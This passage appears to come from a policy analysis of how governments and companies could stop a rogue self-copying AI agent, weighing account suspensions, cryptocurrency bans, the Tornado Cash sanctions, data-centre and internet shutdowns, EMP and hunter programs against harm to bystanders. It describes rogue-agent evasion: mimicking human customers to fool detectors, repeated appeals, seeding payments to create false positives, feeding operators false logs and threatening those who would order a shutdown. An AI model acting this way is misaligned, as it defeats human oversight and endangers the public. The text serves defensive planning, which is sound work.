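The bank restrictions were mild, and customers could still log in themselves. Michigan's unemployment agency did far more harm with MiDAS, an automated system that decided whether benefit claimants had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent. So about 7 per cent of the re-examined accusations held up, close to the 8.7 per cent in the invented example.

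Rarity was only part of the reason. MiDAS also relied on bad evidence. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who had to report her part-time pay every week although her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment by two. Her employer had reported what she actually earned each week, the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud.

Human involvement seems to have helped, though not enough. Government Technology reports that staff had played some part in a second group of about 28,000 cases. The state reversed about 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed by May 2017, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two groups may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole improvement.

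The accused had trouble defending themselves. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the agency's notices were so poor that people could not appeal in time. When people appealed, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 per cent of cases. Martin's case took a year and a half, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

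Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes a claimant who lost nearly $300 of later benefits every two weeks even though the state had cleared them of fraud. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017.

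Michigan now requires staff to review every fraud accusation. A few years later the agency made the opposite mistake. Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) reports an audit that found the state had overpaid more than $6 billion after March 2020 on claims it should have flagged as possible fraud. The review requirement is probably not the main cause, because the flood of pandemic claims would have strained any system. Still, a company that had recently apologised for a wave of wrongful suspensions might hesitate to suspend accounts that really were rogue.

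### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, mostly during the 2010s. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead officials to demand the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The lowest earners received the largest benefits, so they had the most to repay. Families lost homes and jobs, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

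From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data-protection regulator later ruled that the authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Staff checked the applications that scored highest, but the system didn't show them the reasons for the scores. Reviewers can't easily notice a bad reason they can't see, so human review may achieve little unless the reviewer sees the evidence.

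A detector for rogue agents could produce a similar result without using nationality. It might look for new accounts, shared internet addresses, activity at odd hours and quick transfers abroad. These would fit a rogue agent, but also a migrant who arrived last month, works nights and sends money home. Neither the Dutch nor the Michigan system was looking for AI, however, and a rogue-agent detector would probably become more precise as investigators captured more copies.

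### What appeals reveal about errors

From about May 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had disabled their accounts by mistake, in some cases after accusing them of child sexual exploitation. Some were small traders who lost their main way of reaching customers. Meta admitted a technical error that affected some Facebook groups but denied that mistaken bans had risen more widely. More than 100 people contacted the BBC, and Meta restored several accounts after reporters asked about them. No outside body has re-examined a sample of the bans as Michigan re-examined its cases, so nobody outside the company knows how many were wrong.

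The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hear appeals and report the results. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions in roughly the first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. Independent dispute bodies, which users can turn to next, overturned about half of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These figures cover removed posts and adverts as well as suspended accounts.

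The share of suspensions reversed on appeal can understate the share that were mistaken. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 owners appeal and 30 win. The platform has reversed 3 per cent of its suspensions. If 30 per cent of the owners who didn't appeal were also innocent, it made 300 mistakes. Guilty users have less reason to appeal, which would make the true number smaller. But some innocent users never learn why they were suspended or give up on the form, and reviewers reject some good appeals, which would make it larger.

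The worked example's assumption that everyone appeals is generous. If only 30 per cent of the 100,000 innocent people appealed, and reviewers restored 90 per cent of those accounts, 27,000 people would get their accounts back and 73,000 would not. Getting people to appeal would then matter far more than making reviewers more accurate.

### The people who stay locked out

Even when errors fall at random, those left uncorrected can be concentrated in a few groups, because some people find it much harder to appeal. Suppose a company restores an account only if the owner shows an identity document, and 5 per cent of the 100,000 innocent people have no document it accepts. If reviewers restore 95 per cent of the others, they restore about 90 per cent overall, as in the worked example. But about 9,750 people stay suspended, and 5,000 of them, just over half, are the people without documents.

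The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, most of them in poorer countries. Others have documents that a foreign company's software doesn't recognise, or hold accounts in a name they have since changed. Migrants often face a language barrier. An appeal also takes time and a working phone or email account, and the suspended account may be the one the company uses to contact the owner.

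The harm also depends on what other money or accounts a person can use. Someone with a salary and accounts at two banks can wait a month for an answer. A market seller who takes all payments through one app may not be able to buy stock the next morning, and a person who lives on unemployment benefit may miss a rent payment. A count of wrongful suspensions gives these people equal weight, so it understates the harm when the errors affect people with a single account.

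A company could let suspended customers spend a small amount each day. An allowance of $20 would let an innocent person buy food, but it would also let the 9,500 rogue accounts in the worked example spend a total of $190,000 a day, enough to rent a great deal of computing power. Limiting the allowance to groceries, rent and utility bills would keep most of the benefit for people and help a rogue agent much less, because an agent needs servers. An agent could still try to buy goods for resale, so the limit would have to stay low.

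### Agents that act like customers

These calculations all assume that the detector keeps working as well as it did at the start. A rogue agent that learns which behaviour leads to suspension can stop behaving that way. It can type at a human pace, keep ordinary hours and make the small purchases a household makes.

Suppose the detector gives every account a suspicion score, and that the scores of legitimate and rogue accounts form two bell curves of the same width. Catching 95 per cent of rogue accounts while flagging only 0.1 per cent of legitimate ones would require the average rogue score to be about 4.7 standard deviations above the average legitimate score. If rogue accounts imitated legitimate users well enough to halve that gap, and the company kept the same cut-off for suspension, the detector would catch only about 24 per cent of them. If the company lowered the cut-off to catch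 95 per cent again, it would suspend more than 23 million innocent people. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, but a better disguise always means more missed rogue accounts, more wrongful suspensions, or both.

More honest activity also looks automated as more people send agents to do their shopping and banking. Faulkner, whose firm works with banks, warns that fraud models trained on years of human behaviour may stop some agents that customers sent and approve some that no customer sent.

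Fewer accounts would be wrongly suspended if honest agents had a reliable way to identify themselves. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let an agent signal that it is acting for a customer. If rogue agents could not forge the signal, and most honest agents used it, companies could be more suspicious of automated activity without it. The people wrongly suspected would then mainly be those whose agents were old, home-made or from a small company that hadn't adopted the protocol.

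A rogue agent could also take over a real person's account instead of imitating a person. A detector would correctly flag the activity, but suspending the account would punish its owner. In this case the company does better to cancel the agent's access and leave the account open, which is easier if the agent has its own login. Banks are already studying how to detect when one of their own agents starts using a human employee's credentials, according to Hindustan Times.

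Appeals have the same weakness, because an agent can appeal many more times than a person, who may try only once or twice. If each appeal had an independent 5 per cent chance of fooling a reviewer, ten appeals per account would restore about 40 per cent of the 9,500 suspended rogue accounts, or 3,800, compared with 475 after one appeal each. Allowing only one appeal per account would prevent this, but it would also shut out people whose first appeal failed because, like Martin, they didn't know what they were accused of.

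## Banning or restricting cryptocurrency networks

A payment company can suspend an AI agent's account because the company runs the payment system. Nobody runs Bitcoin or Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrency networks, in the same way. Anyone with the secret key to a wallet can spend the coins in it, and a program can hold a key as easily as a person.

Banning or restricting cryptocurrency networks could matter a great deal to a rogue agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents have no legal identity to show a bank, so they would have to buy computing power and access to AI models from services that accept cryptocurrency. Identity checks do seem to hinder agents, since models struggled with them in the self-replication tests cited in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino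 and Juels, 2025) would treat the ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself. It mentions an agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during development without being told to.

### Where a state can apply pressure

Bitcoin and Ethereum are permissionless networks, so anyone can hold coins, send them or help process payments without approval. Thousands of computers keep copies of one public ledger, the blockchain, and add new payments to it in batches called blocks. On Bitcoin, miners compete to add the next block by using computing power. On Ethereum, the software randomly picks a validator, who has deposited coins as security, to add it. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, explains that the designers meant these networks to be "censorship resistant", so that no one could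 shut a user out. But most people reach the networks through companies, which states can give orders to.

| Pressure point | What a state can order | What keeps working | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges, which swap coins for ordinary money | Identity checks, account freezes, closure | Payments between users, and trades arranged person to person | Everyone who buys or sells coins |
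| Miners and validators | An end to mining, or to processing certain payments | The network, while enough machines abroad keep running | Lawful operators, and users whose payments slow down |
| Front ends, the websites and apps through which people use a network | Closure, or refusal to serve certain wallets | Direct use by anyone who can write the code | People without technical skills |
| Issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar | A freeze on the tokens in a given wallet | Coins that have no issuer, such as bitcoin | Owners of wrongly frozen wallets |
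| Internet providers | Blocks on exchanges' sites and on computers in the network | Connections through relays abroad | Sites that share the blocked addresses |

Closing a front end mainly stops people and is a poor way to stop an agent, because an agent that can program doesn't need a website.

Freezing wallets through stablecoin issuers is the most precise of these measures, and issuers already do it widely. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) counted 2,759 wallets that the issuers of USDT and USDC had frozen, holding about $1.41 billion in USDT and $108 million in USDC. The US government had not publicly listed more than 94 per cent of these wallets, so the issuers had acted on their own judgement or on unpublished requests. Acting without a public listing lets issuers move quickly, but an innocent owner may find the freeze hard to appeal.

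### China, Nigeria and Bolivia

China has restricted cryptocurrency more forcefully than any other large economy. When it moved against bitcoin exchanges in 2017, the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading fell from about 90 per cent to under 10 per cent within days, according to *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025). Some of the trade moved elsewhere. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) reports that trading rose by more than 25 per cent in Korean won and by 20 per cent in Japanese yen, and that Chinese sites matching buyers directly with sellers also grew.

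In mid-2021 China banned cryptocurrency mining, and that September its central bank declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. China's share of the world's bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China’s Bitcoin mining exodus*. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) reports from Cambridge University data that the share fell from 34.3 per cent in June to zero in July. It rose to 22.3 per cent in September and was still 21.1 per cent in January 2022.

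*Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) argues that miners are unlikely to have rebuilt so much in a month. Its estimates locate miners using data supplied by mining pools, and miners can hide behind foreign relays. Many Chinese miners probably never stopped, and switched back to local relays once they felt safer. The reported figure of zero was therefore probably wrong, and anyone who judged the ban by it in August would have thought the ban a complete success.

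The network hardly suffered. Bitcoin's total computing power fell to a low in late June, had almost fully recovered by December and set a record in February 2022. Payments were slower for a few weeks, until the software compensated by making mining easier. Many of the departing miners moved to Kazakhstan, where they probably contributed to repeated power cuts. Kazakhstan also raised taxes on mining after they arrived.

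On February 5, 2021, Nigeria's central bank told banks to close accounts involved in transactions with cryptocurrency exchanges. Muvunyi (2021), in *Nigeria's crypto crackdown causes confusion*, describes the anger of Nigerians who had used cryptocurrency as a safe haven in a weak economy with inflation around 17 per cent. Some Nigerians also had reason to distrust banks, because the authorities had recently frozen the accounts of people who organised protests against police brutality.

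Nigeria's ban does not seem to have reduced use for long. Nairametrics' *Nigerians increasingly using Bitcoin since CBN’s Crypto ban* reports that person-to-person bitcoin trading rose 27 per cent in the first 85 days, to about $103 million on two platforms. Bitcoin's price was much higher than a few months earlier, so the number of coins traded may not have risen. Adesina (2021), in *Nigerian Bitcoin P2P weekly trading volume drops by 43%*, reports that trading fell to $9.4 million in one week that November. But it grew 16 per cent over the ban's first year, according to Adesina (2022), in *Nigeria’s Bitcoin P2P trading surge by 16% since CBN enforced crypto ban*.

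Using a broader measure, the research firm Chainalysis estimated that Nigeria's cryptocurrency transactions rose 9 per cent to $56.7 billion in the year to June 2023. The central bank lifted most of the ban that December. PYMNTS's *Central Bank of Nigeria Lifts Ban on Transacting in Crypto* reports that cryptocurrency firms now need a licence and that banks still may not trade or hold the coins themselves. Nobody knows how fast use would have grown without the ban. But the ban did push customers from exchanges, which can check identities and keep records, towards trades with strangers, which would make it harder for officials to find a rogue agent.

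Bolivia's experience suggests that a payment ban can hold down cryptocurrency use. Its central bank barred electronic payments for cryptocurrency in December 2020 and cancelled the rule on June 25, 2024 (Banco Central de Bolivia, *El BCB en coordinación con ASFI y UIF actualiza normativa*, 2024). Trading then rose more than sixfold, from $46.5 million in the first half of 2024 to $294 million in the first half of 2025 (Banco Central de Bolivia, *En un año las operaciones en activos virtuales crecieron*, 2025). The bank says people used cryptocurrency for remittances, small purchases and other payments abroad.

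Bolivia was also short of dollars, so demand would probably have risen anyway. In Los Tiempos' *A falta de dólares, la banca migra a las criptomonedas* (2026), the current economy minister says the previous government lifted the ban practically out of desperation and made the currency market more chaotic. He still wants to regulate cryptocurrency rather than ban it again, because many people adopted it out of necessity. A worldwide ban would hurt such people most, because people in countries with stable currencies would still have bank accounts that hold their value.

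### The Tornado Cash sanctions

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program rather than a company. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which hides the link between sender and recipient on Ethereum. Payments on Ethereum are public, so a friend who pays you back for dinner can look up everything else your wallet has done. Tornado Cash users deposit a fixed amount, say 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new wallet. If 1,000 people have deposited, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to its depositor. Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. The developers had made the core program unalterable in 2020, so nobody could switch it off.

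The main study, *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024), found that the mixer's weekly transactions fell by about 72 per cent. Average weekly deposits dropped from 1,184 to 307, and the number of new depositing wallets fell by about three-quarters. The main websites went down, and some exchanges refused transactions linked to the mixer. Dutch police arrested one of its developers that week, which probably frightened users too.

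The mixer still worked, however. After a rush of withdrawals, money gradually returned, and three of the four pools held more on average after the sanctions than before. The pool for deposits of 100 ether, which holds most of the value, held about 4,300 ether less, leaving the four pools together with about 2,000 ether less. By contrast, *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), which follows three blockchains to June 2025, finds lasting damage to the mixer, with no rebound after the sanctions ended. Its data stop only three months after the sanctions ended, which is a short time for users to come back.

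Neither result shows how a rogue agent would respond. Wallets are not labeled with names, so the New York Fed researchers could not tell who stopped using the mixer. Law-abiding users and those who feared prosecution had the most reason to leave. A thief with stolen coins had less reason, and an agent that nobody can prosecute would have even less.

### Four blocks in five

OFAC also put pressure on the people who process payments. Most Ethereum validators are paid to use blocks assembled by specialist builders, and the two sides deal through intermediaries called relays. Several relays announced that they would refuse blocks containing sanctioned transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that such relays at first handled more than 80 per cent of the blocks supplied this way, though the proportion later fell. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) reports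 that 79 per cent of all blocks complied with the sanctions.

Filtering 79 per cent of Ethereum blocks delays sanctioned transactions only briefly. The network adds a block every 12 seconds, so if the other 21 per cent accept a sanctioned transaction, it waits about five blocks on average, or roughly a minute. Even if 99.9 per cent of blocks refused it, the average wait would be a little over three hours. *SoK* (2022) likewise concludes that the sanctions delayed transactions without excluding them. It also reports that relays were slow to update their filters when OFAC changed its list that November.

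To exclude a payment completely, a majority of validators would have to reject any block that contained it, including blocks built by others. Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt to do this. If validators disagreed about rejecting such blocks, the network would split, and everyone's payments would be uncertain until one side won.

Law seems to have influenced block builders more than money did. In August 2023 a federal court upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks then stopped including its transactions. Among the larger builders, Titan Builder processed almost all the remaining transactions, and it made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks. One builder of that size is enough to get a payment through in about two minutes. Blocks with sanctioned transactions paid 15 to 23 per cent less in priority fees, so Brownworth and colleagues think the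 builders who included them did so on principle. Some of those builders might refuse to help a known rogue AI, but they would need to know which payments were the AI's.

### Bystanders and the courts

The day after the sanctions, someone used Tornado Cash to send 0.1 ether, then worth less than $200, to each of several hundred wallets, including those of celebrities and the chief executive of the exchange Coinbase. The owners could not refuse the money. Under a literal reading of the rules, Americans among them now held sanctioned property and had to report it. Automated screening on the front ends of some lending and trading services locked out recipients until the operators adjusted their filters. OFAC said in September that it would not prioritize enforcing the reporting rules against recipients of such gifts.

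If officials blacklisted every wallet that had received money from a rogue agent, the agent could deliberately create false positives by sending small sums to thousands of strangers. Officials would then have to block all of those wallets or stop treating a received payment as evidence. A rule that considered only payments a person had sent would avoid the problem, because nobody can make a wallet send money without its key.

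The sanctions also affected people with lawful reasons for privacy. One of six users who sued the Treasury had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine anonymously. Americans whose money was still in the pools needed a government licence to take it out. In November 2024 a federal appeals court overturned the 2023 ruling. The sanctions law lets the government block property, and the court held that a program nobody can own, change or control is not property. It left any update of the 1977 law to Congress. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

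US officials might therefore need a new law before they could sanction a whole network during a rogue AI emergency. The 1977 statute is also limited to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and an AI that belongs to nobody is neither a foreign country nor a foreign national. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers are ordinary companies, so officials could give them orders much sooner.

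### The argument over a blanket ban

A blanket ban would make it illegal everywhere to hold, exchange, mine or accept cryptocurrency. The best argument for one is that even an imperfect ban could slow or stop a rogue AI's spread. Suppose each copy of the AI earns $50 a day, spends $30 a day on servers, and needs $60 to set up another copy. It can save that much in three days. If a ban cut its income by a fifth, to $40 a day, saving the $60 would take six days, because the server bill stays the same. If a ban cut its income by two-fifths, it would have no money left to set up new copies.

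Slower growth would also make removal easier. Qu and colleagues point out that a population survives when new copies start faster than defenders take old ones down. If investigators remove 15 per cent of the copies each day, a population that would otherwise double every three days still grows by about 7 per cent a day. If a ban slowed the doubling time to six days, the same removals would shrink the population by about 5 per cent a day.

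The usual objection to a ban is that agents would use stolen bank accounts instead, or hire people to open accounts for them. Marino and Juels note that companies including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe are already building ways for agents to pay through ordinary payment networks. Supporters of a ban can reply that these substitutes cost more and fail more often. A hired person takes a share and can disappear with the rest, and a bank can freeze an account or reverse a transfer. In the example, a helper who kept a fifth of the income would halve the rate of growth.

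That reply assumes that the copies pay for their computers. The criminal tool that Symantec found ran on its victims' machines, and copies on captured TV boxes would pay nothing for hardware or electricity. Losing a fifth of their income would then matter far less, and copies that spread by hacking might not need an income at all. It is also unclear how much agents can earn. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a benchmark of freelance projects, of which the best agent completed 2.5 per cent, although that result predates the current models. If legitimate work pays so little, a population would be more likely to support itself by stealing money or computing power, and a cryptocurrency ban would affect only part of that theft.

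A ban could also make copies of a rogue AI harder to find. Bitcoin and Ethereum keep a permanent public record of every payment, so investigators who identified one copy's wallet could look for others that paid the same supplier. They would lose some of this evidence if a ban led the copies to use informal networks of hired people instead. Mixers make the record less useful because they obscure who paid whom. Restricting only mixers would preserve the public record and leave an agent fewer payments by other users to hide among.

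If people hold $2 trillion in cryptocurrency and a worldwide ban halves its value, they would lose $1 trillion. That is about as much as the loss in the earlier example of a shutdown that halted a tenth of the world economy for a month. The loss would also be hard to undo, since few would trust the coins again if governments lifted the ban. All this assumes that almost every country takes part, which China's experience makes doubtful.

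A narrower rule could provide most of the benefit of a ban with much less harm to ordinary users. A rogue agent that needs money mainly needs it for computing power, so governments could require companies that sell computing power for cryptocurrency to check their customers' identities, as Barnett and colleagues propose for cloud companies generally. Those customers would lose some privacy, but a Nigerian saver or a Bolivian family receiving money from abroad would notice no change. Agents could still buy from sellers in countries without the rule or pay someone to pass the check, but either would raise their costs, which is also the aim of a blanket ban.

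## Shutting down compute, power and the internet

A rogue agent that has lost its accounts and wallets can keep running until somebody stops the computer it is on. Officials can try to stop it by closing a data centre, cutting its electricity or taking down the networks that connect it to other machines.

### Cutting off one building

Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not both quickly and lawfully cut off a data centre's electricity to stop an AI system. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules provide no urgent way to disconnect an industrial site and were not designed for a program in one building that endangers people thousands of miles away. If the operator refused to help, officials would probably need a court order, and the agent might copy itself to another site while they waited.

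The closest existing authority is an emergency order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the Energy Department has generally used these orders to let power plants run at full capacity during heat waves and cold snaps, exempt from the usual pollution rules. In 2026 the department also began allowing grid operators to move large users, including data centres, onto their own backup generators. Such an order takes the building off the grid but leaves its computers running, so to stop an agent, officials would also need the authority to shut down the generators.

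The legal gap matters most in a moderate emergency, because officials facing a catastrophe might quickly disregard the law. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the firm running the hacking agent has licensed a model from a developer and adapted it, so the developer can't switch the agent off. The agent gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. A capable agent could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry it out. If so, the voluntary steps would be most likely to fail against the most dangerous systems.

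Congress could create a faster procedure, but Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals, including the kill-switch bills, focus on who should decide to stop a system, not on how to do it. Officials would also have to find the building where the system is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in many places that are smaller and less visible than the data centre where it was trained.

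### Backup generators and the grid

Engineers design data centres to survive power cuts. Batteries carry the load until diesel generators start, and many sites store fuel for a day or more. In July 2026 a fault on a transmission line in Ashburn, Virginia, prompted data centres there to switch to backup power, as pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports. Demand on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts almost at once, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

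If a utility disconnected a data centre at noon, diesel generators might keep an agent running until the next day or later, and the operator could order more fuel. To stop the agent sooner, officials would have to persuade the operator to turn off the generators or send people in to do it. But an operator willing to turn off the generators could turn off the computers without a power cut. Cutting the grid connection therefore seems useful mainly against an operator who refuses to cooperate, and then only if officials can also cut off the fuel supply.

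Disconnecting many data centres at once could harm everyone else on the grid, because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. The think tank IFP says a data centre can cut its demand by gigawatts in a fraction of a second, while an aluminium smelter has to reduce its demand slowly, which gives grid operators time to react. Inside Climate News' *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules on Data Centers* describes an incident in which 60 data centres switched to backup power together and demand fell by 1,500 megawatts. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid said this could have caused a voltage spike, but operators brought the voltage back to normal.

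The July 2026 drop was about twice as large. ZURB, a design company, says lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago and the grid took 11 minutes to settle. Neither incident caused a wide blackout, and both came without warning. Officials who planned a shutdown could disconnect the sites in stages while power plants reduced their output. But a staged shutdown would give an agent at the last site time to notice the others being disconnected.

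### The other tenants

A colocation data centre may hold the computers of hospitals, banks, shops, local governments and telephone companies. Each customer normally rents its own racks, with a separate electricity supply to each rack, so the operator can switch off one customer alone. A utility can only cut power to the whole building. In a cloud data centre, programs belonging to different customers often share a machine, so the cloud company has to stop the right program. In both cases the harm to bystanders depends heavily on whether the operator cooperates, because only the operator can limit the shutdown to its target.

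Large companies usually keep a copy of their systems in another city, so losing one building might slow them down for an hour, but a small hospital may have no second copy. To estimate the damage, officials therefore need to know which tenants have a backup elsewhere, not just how many tenants the building has.

Some of these buildings also hold internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) notes that the major exchanges occupy a handful of buildings, and cites an estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of internet traffic in 2016 passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia. That estimate is old and probably too high, but closing a Loudoun building that houses an exchange could still slow the internet for people who have nothing to do with the company inside it.

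### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer's RAND paper examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: shutting down the internet, setting off electromagnetic pulses, and releasing specialised AI programs against the rogue one. He considers them only for a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He judges their damage and chances of success in words, without giving odds or cost figures.

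He describes three ways to shut down the internet, which officials could combine.

| Method | How it works | What would keep traffic moving |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | The largest carriers stop announcing which addresses they can reach | Smaller networks, automatic repairs, and routes that a capable AI sets up for itself |
| Disabling the name system | Twelve organisations shut down the 13 root servers, the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses | Saved copies of the records, and direct use of numerical addresses |
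| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Crews unplug the busiest exchange points and undersea cables | Over 1,000 other exchanges, satellites and private links |

If all the largest carriers withdrew their routes together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of them are probably based outside the United States, so the US government would need other governments to cooperate or would have to coerce foreign companies.

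Disabling the name system would be easier to arrange, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would fail after about a day. But Vermeer points out that the system exists for human convenience, and a clever AI could use numerical addresses instead. Disabling it would therefore cut off bystanders much more reliably than it would cut off the AI.

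Physically disconnecting the internet is the most robust method but also the slowest. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchanges and important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible. Even removing all the exchanges would probably slow worldwide traffic without stopping it.

Vermeer emphasises that none of the three would eradicate the rogue AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies without being able to use the internet. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of factories and power plants would lose connections they rely on. He expects an unprepared shutdown to cause "massive economic harm" and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which services fail and for how long.

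A partial shutdown might still be worthwhile if it greatly slowed the AI's spread, for example by forcing copies to send weights over a slow satellite link. Investigators with prearranged radio or private networks could use the extra time. Without those networks, the shutdown might slow the investigators more than the AI.

### Nuclear pulses and programs that hunt

A nuclear warhead could be detonated high above the atmosphere to destroy the computers that a rogue AI runs on, or the power lines that supply them. The detonation produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. Near its peak strength, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which may be enough to destroy small electronic parts. Longer wires pick up more energy.

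Vermeer calculates that one warhead would produce strong electromagnetic fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them while the upper atmosphere recovered. Even then, nobody knows how many computers would fail, and the only real test would be to set off a pulse.

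A windowless building with metal siding also reduces the pulse's field about tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities are especially well shielded. Power lines are exposed, so a pulse might leave the AI's servers intact but cut off electricity to the cities around them. Other nuclear states could mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that pulses may not be viable, and that cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better if officials could identify a target.

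The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other programs, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue copies. Both would need strong hacking skills, and the vermin would also have to rewrite themselves to survive on unfamiliar machines.

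Bystanders might find the vermin nearly as unwelcome as the rogue AI population they were meant to stop. A government program could make a household's laptop extremely slow by using up its computing power, and could take over a hospital's computers in the same way. Vermeer would ideally include a way to switch the vermin off, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Without an off switch, officials would have created a second self-copying population that nobody could remove.

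Hunter programs could do less damage, since they would delete only what they recognised as rogue. They would have large data centres reserved for their use, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. But restrictions strict enough to keep a hunter under control might also make it too weak to win. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than pulses or an internet shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative.

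He suggests using hunter programs first, because they need the internet to reach infected machines, then shutting down the internet to stop the survivors from spreading, and using pulses only as a last resort. He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should agree in advance on local and national responses, which would do less harm than one country acting alone against the whole world.

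### Losing AI services

Closing data centres would also take away AI services that firms and households use every day. If officials withdrew one model, the loss would depend mostly on whether customers could switch to another. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted a few weeks at most, and customers could use older Anthropic models or a competitor's in the meantime. However, a firm that changes models usually has to test and adjust its instructions again.

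Switching was also possible when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and offered the newer GPT-5 instead, but many users protested. Some had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, and a more capable model with a different manner didn't replace it for them. An estimate in money would leave out most of what these users lost. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. When the company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and thousands signed petitions to keep it.

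A shutdown of all the leading models would be much worse, because there would be nothing comparable to switch to. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79 per cent said their organisation had no tested way to stop a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. Still, firms that have never practised stopping their agents have probably never practised working without them.

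Suppose 200 million workers each save an hour per working day by using AI, and each hour is worth $30. Losing every AI service would cost them $6 billion a day. Suppose also that firms produce another $6 billion of goods and services a day through processes that need an AI model, and that staff could do half the work by hand. The total loss would be $9 billion per working day, about 3 per cent of the world's daily output. A week would cost $45 billion and a month about $190 billion.

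All of these inputs are guesses. If workers saved only 15 minutes a day, the loss would fall by half. The loss would be larger if firms had dismissed the people who used to do the work, because the remaining staff could not do half of it by hand. The daily loss would probably fall after a few weeks as firms rehired or found other software. At $9 billion a working day, a shutdown lasting a year would cost over $2 trillion. Buterin's proposed pause would cost less, since it leaves 1 to 10 per cent of computing power available, and governments or markets could direct that share to the most valuable uses.

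### Two outages for scale

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of the crashed machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Someone had to restart most of them by hand and delete a file, so repairs took days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

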